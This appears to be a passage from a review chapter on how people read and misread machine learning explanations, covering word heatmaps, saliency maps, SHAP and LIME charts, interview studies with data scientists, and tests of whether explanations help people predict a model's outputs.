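These studies were about single words. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked whether using colours or bars affects how well people think they can predict a whole system, and how well they actually can.

The system was a very simple sentiment classifier. It looked up each word's positive or negative score in a dictionary, added the scores, and labeled the sentence positive if the total was above zero. The word scores fully determined each decision, so the explanations didn't need a surrogate model.

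The classifier makes predictable mistakes. If "like" scores +0.3 and "not" scores −0.6, "I do not like it!" totals −0.3 and is correctly labeled negative. But the classifier doesn't handle contractions, so "I don't like it!" totals +0.3 and is labeled positive. It also labels "Not bad!" negative, because it has no rule for one word reversing another.

Participants first studied 20 sentences with the classifier's decisions, half of which were wrong. They then predicted its decisions on 20 new sentences, half of which it also got wrong, and answered a six-item questionnaire about how predictable the system seemed. The 200 participants were in eight groups of 25. One group saw no explanations, one saw heatmaps and one saw bar charts. Three more groups had the same conditions plus a tool for trying out their own sentences. The last two groups saw no explanations, and their classifier had random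 noise added to its word scores.

The heatmaps and bars showed the size of each word's score but not its sign. In the example above, "not" and "like" would both be coloured, with "not" darker, but a reader would have to work out from the decisions that the two words have opposite effects. Because both formats lack the sign, the study is a fair comparison of colours and bars but a weak test of whether a complete explanation helps people predict the system.

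People who did not use the interactive tool felt the system was more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts (p = 0.010). The estimated difference was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who used the tool, the estimated rating was slightly lower with heatmaps than with bar charts.

The format had no detectable effect on correct predictions (p = 0.24), but this is not good evidence that the explanations were useless. People with heatmaps got an estimated 5 percentage points more predictions right than people with no explanation, and people with bars got 4 points more. The margin of error for heatmaps runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the true benefit could be nothing or as much as two extra correct answers out of 20. The evidence that heatmaps are no better than bars for prediction is also limited, although the two estimates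 differ by only one point.

Much of the problem is that the groups are small. With 25 people in each, a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Schuff, Adel and Vu used a regression that draws on all 200 participants, which helps. But about a fifth of the people offered the interactive tool never used it, and the analysis counted them with those who had no tool, so the groups no longer exactly match the random assignment.

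The regression also controlled for answers to another questionnaire, on how transparent, understandable and predictable the system seemed. Those answers correlated 0.86 with the predictability ratings, so the 0.30-point difference is between people who gave similar answers to very similar questions. The gap between the plain group averages might be larger or smaller.

Participants also trusted the system less with heatmaps than with bars (p = 0.005) or no explanation (p = 0.004), even though people who found the system more predictable generally trusted it more. A designer who measured only one of these feelings could reach the wrong conclusion about the other. More trusting participants made fewer correct predictions. The classifier got half the test sentences wrong, so anyone who always expected it to be right would make the wrong prediction on all of those.

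### Why colours and bars might feel different

Schuff, Adel and Vu suggest that "within-the-bar bias" explains part of the difference. When a bar shows an average, people tend to think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above its top. Readers of the word bars might similarly underestimate importance and end up with a vaguer idea of how the system works. The researchers recommend filling the rest of each bar's frame with a second colour, which reduced the bias in earlier research on averages.

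They did not test this design, and the bias may not apply here because a word's score is a single number, with no individual values scattered around the top of the bar. The explanation does fit the 2022 experiment, in which people gave lower ratings when they saw bars than when they saw colours. A simpler possible explanation is that a framed bar shows how far the word's score is from the maximum, while a reader looking at a medium red may not know how dark the red can get. In that case, the bars might give the more accurate impression.

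According to the published coefficients, noise in the classifiers reduced participants' correct predictions by about 15 to 17 percentage points, yet people found the noisy systems just as predictable. Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the system and doing so correctly was only 0.05.

The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Participants could already tell whether a restaurant review was positive, so they may have confused knowing the right answer with knowing the classifier's answer. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and meaningless categories, where this confusion was impossible, participants' ratings did differ between more and less predictable systems. The illusion could explain why participants didn't notice the noise, but not the difference between colours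 and bars, because both groups read the same familiar sentences.

### From a million attributions to a picture

An image can have a million attributions, one for each pixel, while a sentence has only a few. That is too many to print as numbers on the image, so the designer has to decide how to turn them into colours. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, showed how much these decisions can matter even when the attributions stay the same.

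The obvious method makes brightness proportional to attribution. If $a$ is a pixel's attribution and $c$ is the value that gets full brightness, then on the usual scale from 0 to 255

$$\text{brightness} = 255 \times \frac{\min(a, c)}{c}$$

In the simplest version, $c$ is the largest attribution in the image. This works poorly because a few pixels have very large attributions and many have small ones. For a photograph of a fireboat, the simplest map looked almost the same as one showing only the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. The simplest map highlighted the water jets on the left but missed those on the right and the boat itself. Across 63 images, a map would have to show around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total attribution.

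Choosing a lower $c$ solves this by clipping the scale. To see 75% of the fireboat's attribution, a reader must be able to see pixels with values as low as 1/25 of the largest. The plain map gives the faintest of these a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Setting $c$ at the 99th percentile raises their brightness to about 51, which is visible. But the top 1% of pixels then all get the same brightness, so the reader can't tell which of them matter most.

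A reader who doesn't know where the designer clipped the scale can draw the wrong conclusion from either version. The plain map suggests that the network used one small part of the picture, and the clipped map can make a region with a modest attribution look as important as the strongest one.

A saliency map can also show or hide the sign of each pixel's attribution. A map of absolute values gives the same colour to evidence for and against a class, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this can make two very different networks look alike. They use green for positive and red for negative. However, positive and negative pixels often lie side by side along the same edge, perhaps because the network detects edges, and showing both then adds clutter without adding much information. In other cases, a whole object counts against the prediction, so its sign matters. The researchers recommend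 showing experts both signs first and hiding the negative ones only if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

Finally, overlaying the attributions on the image can hide details that the reader wants to check, while showing them in a separate picture makes them harder to match to the image. One compromise is to outline the important regions. The software fills small holes, removes stray dots, groups the remaining pixels into connected regions and outlines those with the most attribution. The image stays visible, but small regions and differences in attribution within a region are lost.

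### Which maps doctors preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tried these designs with five ophthalmologists, using a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. For each retinal image, a doctor made a diagnosis and then chose which of two maps of the same attributions better supported it. Two doctors assessed every image.

In the first comparison, on 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain map to a clipped one by about two to one. They said the plain map more often missed important features and the clipped map more often highlighted irrelevant ones. In the second, on 51 images, they preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they did not choose the outlines, they said the outlines had missed something. The researchers did not compare plain maps with outlines directly.

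The clipping was probably too strong for this purpose. It gave full brightness to everything above the 95th percentile, a lower limit than in the fireboat example. But for one patient with severe disease, the plain map left out many small haemorrhages, and both doctors preferred the clipped version. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore suggest a slider that lets the reader set the clipping.

The experiment recorded the preferences of only five people and did not measure whether any map improved their diagnoses. Preferences also don't distinguish a cluttered map from a network that relies on something irrelevant, since a doctor can call a highlighted region irrelevant in either case. In one retinal image, the clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge, which is not a sign of disease. The network may have learned that certain cameras produced more images of sick patients. A doctor might prefer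 a map without the notch, but that map would hide a fault that a developer needs to know about.

### Predicting an image classifier

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. They used a network that could label 20 kinds of object in photographs and was good but far from perfect, so that participants would have weaknesses to discover.

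Each of the 64 participants saw 14 photographs of cats or horses and predicted whether the network would recognize the animal. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples along with the network's successes and failures. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, with red for evidence in favour of a label and blue for evidence against it. All participants earned an extra £0.50 for every correct answer.

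People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14, and guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The maps may have helped a little, but participants still predicted the network poorly.

The participants also listed features that they thought the network used or ignored. Those who saw maps more often mentioned features that maps can highlight. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this drew attention away from other properties. For instance, a map can mark a horse's legs but has no obvious way to show that the whole photograph is blurred. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest moving beyond explanations of single cases.

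The study used only one drawing style. The researchers chose their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, partly because people in a pilot study preferred its contours to LIME's patches. A different colour scale or an outline might have led to better predictions. But with any of the drawing choices above, readers would still have to work out from 12 separate maps how the network will treat a new photograph.

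### Which distortions a new chart can remove

Distortions created by the drawing itself are the easiest to remove. Changing the colours does little to reduce distortions that come from readers' beliefs or from what the attributions leave out.

| Distortion | Possible change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer words seem more important | Bars of equal width | Removed the effect in one experiment |
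| Evidence for and against looks the same | A separate colour for each sign | Restores the sign by design; no test of readers |
| Most of an image's attribution is invisible | A clipped colour scale | Makes more visible, but hides differences at the top |
| Ratings drift over a series | Corrected colours | Removed the drift, but distorted word length in a new way |
| Neighbouring words affect each other | One colour per phrase | Untested |
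| Readers judge words relative to the rest of the sentence | Bars with a fixed scale | Did not remove the effect |
| Readers rely on their own view of what matters | No successful redesign | Disappeared with real attributions, for unclear reasons |

Bars are a reasonable choice for a short sentence if the reader needs to compare words closely. On a full page of text, they take up a lot of space and separate the attributions from the words, so a heatmap may be more practical. Showing a word's value when the reader points at it would allow exact comparisons while keeping the colours. For images, designers should at least report where they clipped the colour scale and whether it includes negative values.

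## Interviews and observation: how people use the plots and what they read into them

A quiz can show that someone misread a chart, but rarely why. Researchers who watch people work and ask them to think aloud can often see the mistake happen. But they usually watch one or two dozen volunteers with no comparison group, so they can't establish how common a mistake is or which chart causes it.

### Six questions about a model

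In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners and reviewed earlier work to find out what people want from an explanation. They identified six kinds of question and illustrated them with a model of house prices. A waterfall plot of one house is enough to fully answer only the first kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Does one house's waterfall plot answer it? |
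|---|---|---|
| Single case | What contributed to this house's price? | Yes |
| Comparison | What distinguishes these five houses? | Only with a plot for each house |
| "What if" | How would an extra bedroom change the price? | No |
| Similar cases | Which other houses are like this one? | No |
| Regions of error | Can I trust the price of a new house if the data are mostly on old ones? | No |
| Overall importance | Which features matter most to the model? | No |

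Readers with one of the other questions in mind may still try to answer it from the waterfall plot. In the house price quiz, 91% of people did this with a "what if" question.

Hohman and colleagues then built Gamut, a program that explains generalized additive models with a curve for each feature, a waterfall chart for each case, and a table of the data. Twelve data scientists at a large technology company used it to explore two models each. All of them managed to answer the questions they were given, but some at first thought a waterfall chart described the whole model. People new to machine learning tended to use the waterfall charts and more experienced people the curves, while the most experienced moved easily between the two.

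One participant noticed that the many small bars at the end of a waterfall chart sometimes added up to a sizeable part of the prediction. Software often hides or merges these bars to save space, and a reader who looks only at the top few features would miss them.

Hohman and colleagues also saw that participants were quick to find reasons for what an explanation showed without first asking whether it was correct.

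### Explaining a fault away

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help data scientists notice problems. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built similar problems into a task for eleven others. The task used 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalized additive model with its curves and bars, and five had SHAP's charts for a different model of about the same accuracy.

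| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| Using a model trained on 1994 data today | 10 of 11 |
| Trying to improve the model from only 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

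Participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, as noticing a problem. The average also overstates how useful the plots were, because the last two problems tested general judgment about models more than chart reading. Participants noticed the other four problems only 11 times out of a possible 44. They nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

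Readers can notice a sign of faulty data in a chart without recognising it as one. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so 38-year-olds looked unusually rich. The model learned this pattern, and its chart had a spike at 38. The chart accurately reflected the model, but the spike was a clue that the data was faulty. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

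Another participant, who was using SHAP, did check, by comparing average ages. The result matched SHAP, and the participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the comparison used the same altered ages as the model, so the two would probably have matched whether or not the ages were real. Counting the people who were exactly 38 would have been a better check.

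Since nobody explored the data without an explanation tool, the study can't show that the tools made people less careful. The same participants might have missed the spike in an ordinary graph of income by age.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw some charts in which the feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the other participants did. Few people in any group mentioned being suspicious of the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

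Their written answers help explain why. One person with the rearranged names decided that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, being married and being white pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, whose charts were correct, thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more because they are more likely to inherit. People can make up a story like this for almost any list of features, so a plausible story is poor evidence that the list is right. (Nobody had to put the model into use, however, and some might have been more careful if they had.)

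### What the score stands for

The survey also asked participants what the charts' axes represented. For charts of a single case, only 5.6% described the score axis accurately. Another 16.4% were partly accurate, 23.4% just repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand it. For charts of overall importance, 1.9% gave an accurate description. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the outcomes recorded in the data.

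This was a demanding test, because people can use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis. But someone who mistakes the score for the model's prediction doesn't understand what an attribution is.

In the sessions Kaur and colleagues observed, some participants trusted the tool because it was popular. One admitted to not fully grasping SHAP values but assumed that the software showed them for a good reason. Others had trouble reading the plots. One participant looking at a force plot asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" The same person noticed that the axes of different charts had different ranges, but many others did not, and so misjudged how much each feature contributed. A common scale would easily fix this.

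Labels can't prevent every misreading, because experts use "feature importance" for different quantities. In 2022, Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology studied what data scientists expect an importance score to mean. They distinguished two families of methods, according to *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article on the university's news site, Cursor.

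Gradient methods measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in a feature, while ablation methods measure how it changes when the feature is removed, for example by replacing a person's age with every other possible age and averaging the results. A high ablation score for a 25-year-old's age means that being 25 matters to the prediction, but readers can't tell from the score whether the prediction would rise or fall if the person were older.

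SHAP is an ablation method, and it gives the example house's distance a score of +6. LIME can act as either a gradient method or an ablation method. Its coefficient of −4 from close copies approximates the gradient, but the +8 from its default bins is much closer in meaning to SHAP's +6.

Many of the data scientists Collaris and Weerts interviewed expected the techniques to do something they don't do. Readers who expect a gradient will misread SHAP charts and most LIME charts of tabular data. Some interviewees expected a combination of the two meanings, which Collaris calls "totally incompatible".

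Weerts blames part of the problem on the software being easy to import and widely used, and on its charts looking good. If a result seems illogical, people look for an obscure reason or attribute it to the model's complexity, much as Kaur and colleagues' participants did with the spike at 38.

The confusion persists. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP to explore a model of who survived the Titanic. Even with a tutorial to hand, one of the more expert participants said, "I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope" (it is not).

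### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate their understanding of how complicated things work. This tendency, called the illusion of explanatory depth, may have misled the readers of word heatmaps and bars. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their own understanding lower after they had to explain how something worked. Researchers have also found the effect with topics such as bicycles, tides and voting. It is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities, because people can easily check whether they know them.

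One possible cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. Attribution charts seem likely to encourage this, because they give each named feature a number without showing how much of it comes from interactions with other features, as in the garden and garage example.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had to work out how a whole model behaved from SHAP explanations of single cases. The model used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests in which red cells raised the predicted risk and blue cells lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the exact attribution. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from the base value of 32%. Participants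 could also load more requests or make up their own.

Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers online by themselves. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. After exploring the spreadsheet, they wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of each value and any interactions.

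| Stage | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings. Their test results suggest the lower ratings were justified. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86.

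Chromik and colleagues conclude that non-technical users fall for the illusion when they rely on SHAP explanations. The moderated group's results support this better than the online group's. Nearly half of the moderated group lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, before they knew how well they would do, which is the pattern Rozenblit and Keil found. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed until they learned their results. By then they may just have been reacting to a bad mark, as people might after any hard test.

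It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed to the online group's overconfidence. The group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the rating rose by only 0.42 after it saw them. Some of that rise may have come from spending more time with the model, since no group continued without explanations. The rating then fell by 1.11, to below where it had started, so much of the overconfidence seems to have been there from the beginning.

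Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how people can form a wrong picture of a model from correct explanations. They scanned the colours for patterns and then looked for rules that would always apply. One quickly decided that credit history worked independently of everything else, but later found a request that broke the rule. When something surprised participants, they made up short summaries to remember it, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. These summaries could leave out another feature that mattered, such as gender.

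Some participants also assumed that an effect must keep going in one direction, so that two dependents would have a stronger effect than one. When the model didn't follow this pattern, they called it illogical. All six realized that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They also struggled to tell whether an odd case was an exception or a sign of a general rule, and a chart of one case can't show which it is.

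### Where people look and what they prefer

*Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Meza Martínez, 2023) used an eye tracker to see which parts of an explanation people look at. The experiment compared LIME and SHAP with Anchors, which gives rules, and DiCE, which lists changes that would reverse the prediction. Meza Martínez had redesigned all four displays over three rounds of online tests, so they were not the standard charts. For example, the SHAP display placed a stacked bar above the separate bars and showed the base and predicted probabilities.

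Twenty-two people, nearly all students, looked at explanations of loan decisions and then gave interviews. The eye-tracking analysis covered 19 of them. Participants rated SHAP most useful (7.08 on average), followed by LIME (6.50), DiCE (5.30) and Anchors (5.08). SHAP also came first when participants ranked the displays, and Anchors came last. But the differences in usefulness fell just short of statistical significance, and the differences in ranking were barely significant. No pair of displays differed clearly on either measure.

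Eye tracking showed that people spent the least time looking at the complete display for Anchors' explanations of approved loans, which had two rules on average. With DiCE, people kept going back to the table of the applicant's details, and they paid less attention to the third set of suggested changes than to the first two. Readers of the LIME display concentrated more on the largest attributions than readers of the SHAP display, who also looked a lot at the base and predicted probabilities.

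Meza Martínez suggests that Anchors may take less mental effort. Many participants called it simple, but it also led to one of the clearest misunderstandings in the interviews. Six participants found the rules very strict or specific and criticized the system for considering nothing else. Two worried that applicants could exploit this as a loophole. But a rule in Anchors describes what is enough for a particular prediction, and the model may use many other features elsewhere. Eye tracking can't show whether a short look means that a display is easy to read or that the reader stopped too soon.

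LIME caused a different problem because its display left out a constant that the surrogate adds to the features' contributions. The constant reflects the approval rate in the data, which was about 70%. Suppose it is 70 points and the bars add up to −15. The total is 55, so the model approves the loan, but most of the bars point towards rejection. Three participants found such cases very confusing.

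Several participants liked SHAP's display because it gave the probabilities they needed to make sense of the bars. Participants in the study of an unfair loan model had cared less about the base value, but their quiz never required it. In this study, people were trying to understand why a loan had been approved.

Nearly a third of the participants were also surprised that having "paid back all previous loans" could count against an applicant. In the data, 68% of people with this history got their loans, compared with 70% of all applicants. A small negative attribution could therefore make sense as a comparison with the average applicant, without meaning that repaying loans is bad. Readers who don't make that comparison may conclude that the model is broken. They may still be right to object to the pattern, which a bank would have trouble defending to its customers.

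### Experience changes the mistakes

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also slightly less confident that the explanations (correlation −0.17) and the model (−0.27) were reasonable. Accurate readers tended to be more confident in their understanding (0.49), so people had some sense of how well they were doing.

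Naqvi and colleagues, including Kaur, looked more closely at the effect of experience. They used a test of AI knowledge and an interview to divide participants into 12 experts and 11 novices. All were between 21 and 30, so none of the experts had decades of practice. Everyone had a SHAP tutorial and several kinds of SHAP chart, and could write their own code.

The novices spent more time on the tutorial, studied the charts closely and went back to them before answering questions. They tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the model, and often about the passengers too. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, when the opposite was true, and used this to interpret another prediction. It may have been a slip of the tongue, but the participant did not notice it.

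The experts started with their own ideas and used SHAP to check them. They skimmed charts that looked familiar and often preferred to write code. On ten multiple-choice questions, the experts scored 74% and the novices 81%. The gap is less than one question and, in groups this small, could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices remembered more because they had looked at every chart. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

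Novices liked the simple bars and described denser charts as cluttered or confusing, though they got better at reading the denser ones during the session. Experts called the bars too simplistic. They preferred tables of similar cases with different outcomes and graphs of how the prediction varies with a feature, because these let them draw their own conclusions. Some of these charts help with the "what if" and comparison questions that Hohman and colleagues collected, so the experts may have preferred them as much for the information they contain as for how they are drawn.

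The experts' caution led to a different mistake. When a chart showed a strange pattern that came from the data or the model, several of them blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognized that they might be able to use the chart to find such problems. Kaur and colleagues' participants had accepted the spike at age 38 as a fact about income. These experts would have been more likely to dismiss it as a quirk of the tool, which would also have left the ages unchecked.

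## Tests of whether readers can predict the model

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Simulation tests measure this ability directly by asking people to predict the model's output, rather than answer questions about a chart, and checking whether an explanation helps them.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) traces two tests to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim: forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a new case, and counterfactual simulation, in which they predict its output for an altered case. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that people taking the forward test should see each new case together with its explanation.

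With most of the charts covered so far, that would make the test too easy. A waterfall plot of the example house ends at the prediction, 36. Removing the number doesn't make the test much harder. If a model predicts yes or no and its base value is near even odds, someone who doesn't know what an attribution is could get nearly full marks by checking whether the positive bars add up to more than the negative ones.

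Hase and Bansal therefore had people study some cases with explanations and then predict the model's output on other cases without them. In the counterfactual test, people could still see the explanation of the original case while predicting the output for an altered version, because the explanation didn't cover that version. If alterations rarely changed the output, people could usually be right by answering "same as before", so Hase and Bansal picked alterations that changed it half the time.

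People can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer, because a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so this strategy would be right only 50% of the time. They also measured how well people predicted the model after seeing examples without explanations, since examples alone teach people something.

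When readers can't see the explanation during the test, a low score can reflect poor memory as well as poor understanding. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained cases.

### Linear models with the coefficients on show

The simplest case is a model that is itself linear, because then there is no surrogate that could be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression. Some people had a model with two features and others a model with eight. In each case, half of them saw the coefficients and half saw only the predictions. The two-feature model was

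$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000. For the ordinary apartments in the experiments, the two models' prices were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

After ten practice apartments, each person guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The coefficients stayed on the screen throughout, which is acceptable in a test of whether people can use them.

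The published test statistics imply that showing people both coefficients of a two-feature model cut their average error in guessing its output by about 0.6 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the reduction was about 0.8. Showing eight coefficients made guesses worse than showing none, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. This effect is small, and in the first experiment it is barely distinguishable from chance. But an ideal reader could have worked out either model's output exactly, so the extra coefficients should at least not have made guesses worse.

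Some people seem to have memorized the two coefficients. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the open two-feature model priced new apartments closer to the model's predictions than others did, even before they saw those predictions.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the open two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model, although copying the model would have improved their estimates on average.

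Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting one of the model's mistakes. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature model priced at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there are. People who saw the coefficients moved less far from this inflated price, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. (A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms gave less consistent results.)

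The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, 800 people used only the two-feature model, and some of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with visible coefficients again corrected the model's price less when they saw no warning, but the difference was not significant among people who saw one.

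Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but two coefficients and a constant are not much to take in. The display may instead have drawn people's attention to the two features the model used and away from the bedrooms, which the model didn't use. The warning would help in either case, so the experiment doesn't show which account is right.

### Running a small model by hand

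Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people can do a model's calculations themselves. They asked 1,000 people on Prolific to work through three small models, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had fully tried. The models used two to five inputs with meaningless names like "a" and "b", so that nobody could rely on common sense.

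For the logistic regression, people used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 meant "yes". The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could still see the earlier working but had no blanks for a new calculation.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
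|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 64% for logistic regression overstates how many people could do the sum, because those who guessed could still be right. If everyone who couldn't do the sum guessed at random, only about 27% of people did it correctly. Predicting the model's answer for the changed input should have been easy for anyone who knows what a coefficient is, because they only had to multiply the change by one weight and add the result to the old total.

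Readers can follow a decision tree by making comparisons, without multiplying, which probably explains much of its advantage. A software error also removed two of the tree's inputs for one dataset, though this is unlikely to account for a gap of 13 points. The result matters for charts because readers of any drawing of coefficients still have to do the multiplication themselves. Attribution charts show the products already calculated, but only for the case they explain.

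### LIME and four rivals

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with a different method and different data. One network predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

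In the forward test, people studied 16 cases with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The LIME display showed five features with their weights, the surrogate's constant and the total. The other explanations were Anchors' rules, a list of edits that would reverse the output, a "prototype" method that shows the most similar known case, and a combination of all four methods.

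| Explanation | Gain on text (62.7% before) | Gain on tables (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

These gains are in percentage points and combine the forward and counterfactual tests. Only LIME's gain on tables was statistically significant (p = 0.014), with a confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. Each figure comes from about four people, and with ten comparisons there is roughly a one in eight chance that at least one would look this good by luck. The combination also included LIME, yet oddly it hardly helped with the same tables. Perhaps four explanations at once were too much to take in, or LIME's true benefit is smaller than 11 points.

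Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so some of each gain may come from seeing the same cases a second time. That effect would be the same for all five methods, so it can't explain why LIME did better than the others.

If LIME does help more with tables, it is probably because every row has the same features. Readers can apply what they learn about one person's education to the next person, but most of the words in one film review don't appear in the next.

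The students also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, including text, where it gained one point. In the counterfactual test, a student's rating of an explanation did not reliably indicate whether that student would predict the network correctly.

### Learning to fool a detector of fake reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) suspected that predicting a model's output was too hard a task to reveal partial understanding, because someone may learn that a few words push the model towards one answer and still be unable to predict its answer for a whole text. They therefore also asked people to edit the text so that the model became less confident.

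The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time. One was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, an early language model from Google. The study recruited 173 participants on Mechanical Turk, in seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 practice reviews, most with highlighted words, and 10 test reviews without highlights. A test review followed every two practice reviews, which made it easier to remember what the highlights had shown. While editing a review, people saw the model's confidence change in real time.

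For BERT, Arora and colleagues compared LIME and Integrated Gradients with a "linear student", a linear model trained to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student agreed with BERT on 88% of them. Readers in the linear-student group also saw a list of the 20 words that the student most strongly associated with each answer.

| Help during practice | Correct predictions of BERT | Confidence removed in practice | Confidence removed in the test |
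|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Linear student | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Linear student and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even for the logistic regression, where the highlights were exactly right because they showed the model's own weights. People correctly predicted 54.5% of its answers with those highlights and 53.1% without them. To do much better, they would have had to remember the weights of hundreds of words and add them up.

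Editing separated the methods more clearly. In the test, the student's weights with the word list improved on no help by about 14 points. The student's weights alone improved on it by about 5, but the margin of error ran from just below zero to about 11. The strong result therefore belongs to the combination, and the word list may have done most of the work. (For the logistic regression, highlights gave an advantage of about 3 points in the test. The paper calls this significant at the usual 5% level in its text but only at 10% in its table.)

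LIME did poorly even though people used its highlights. When people replaced a word as their first edit, 67% of those with LIME chose a word from the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with 47% of those with the linear student. But changing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those the linear student highlighted.

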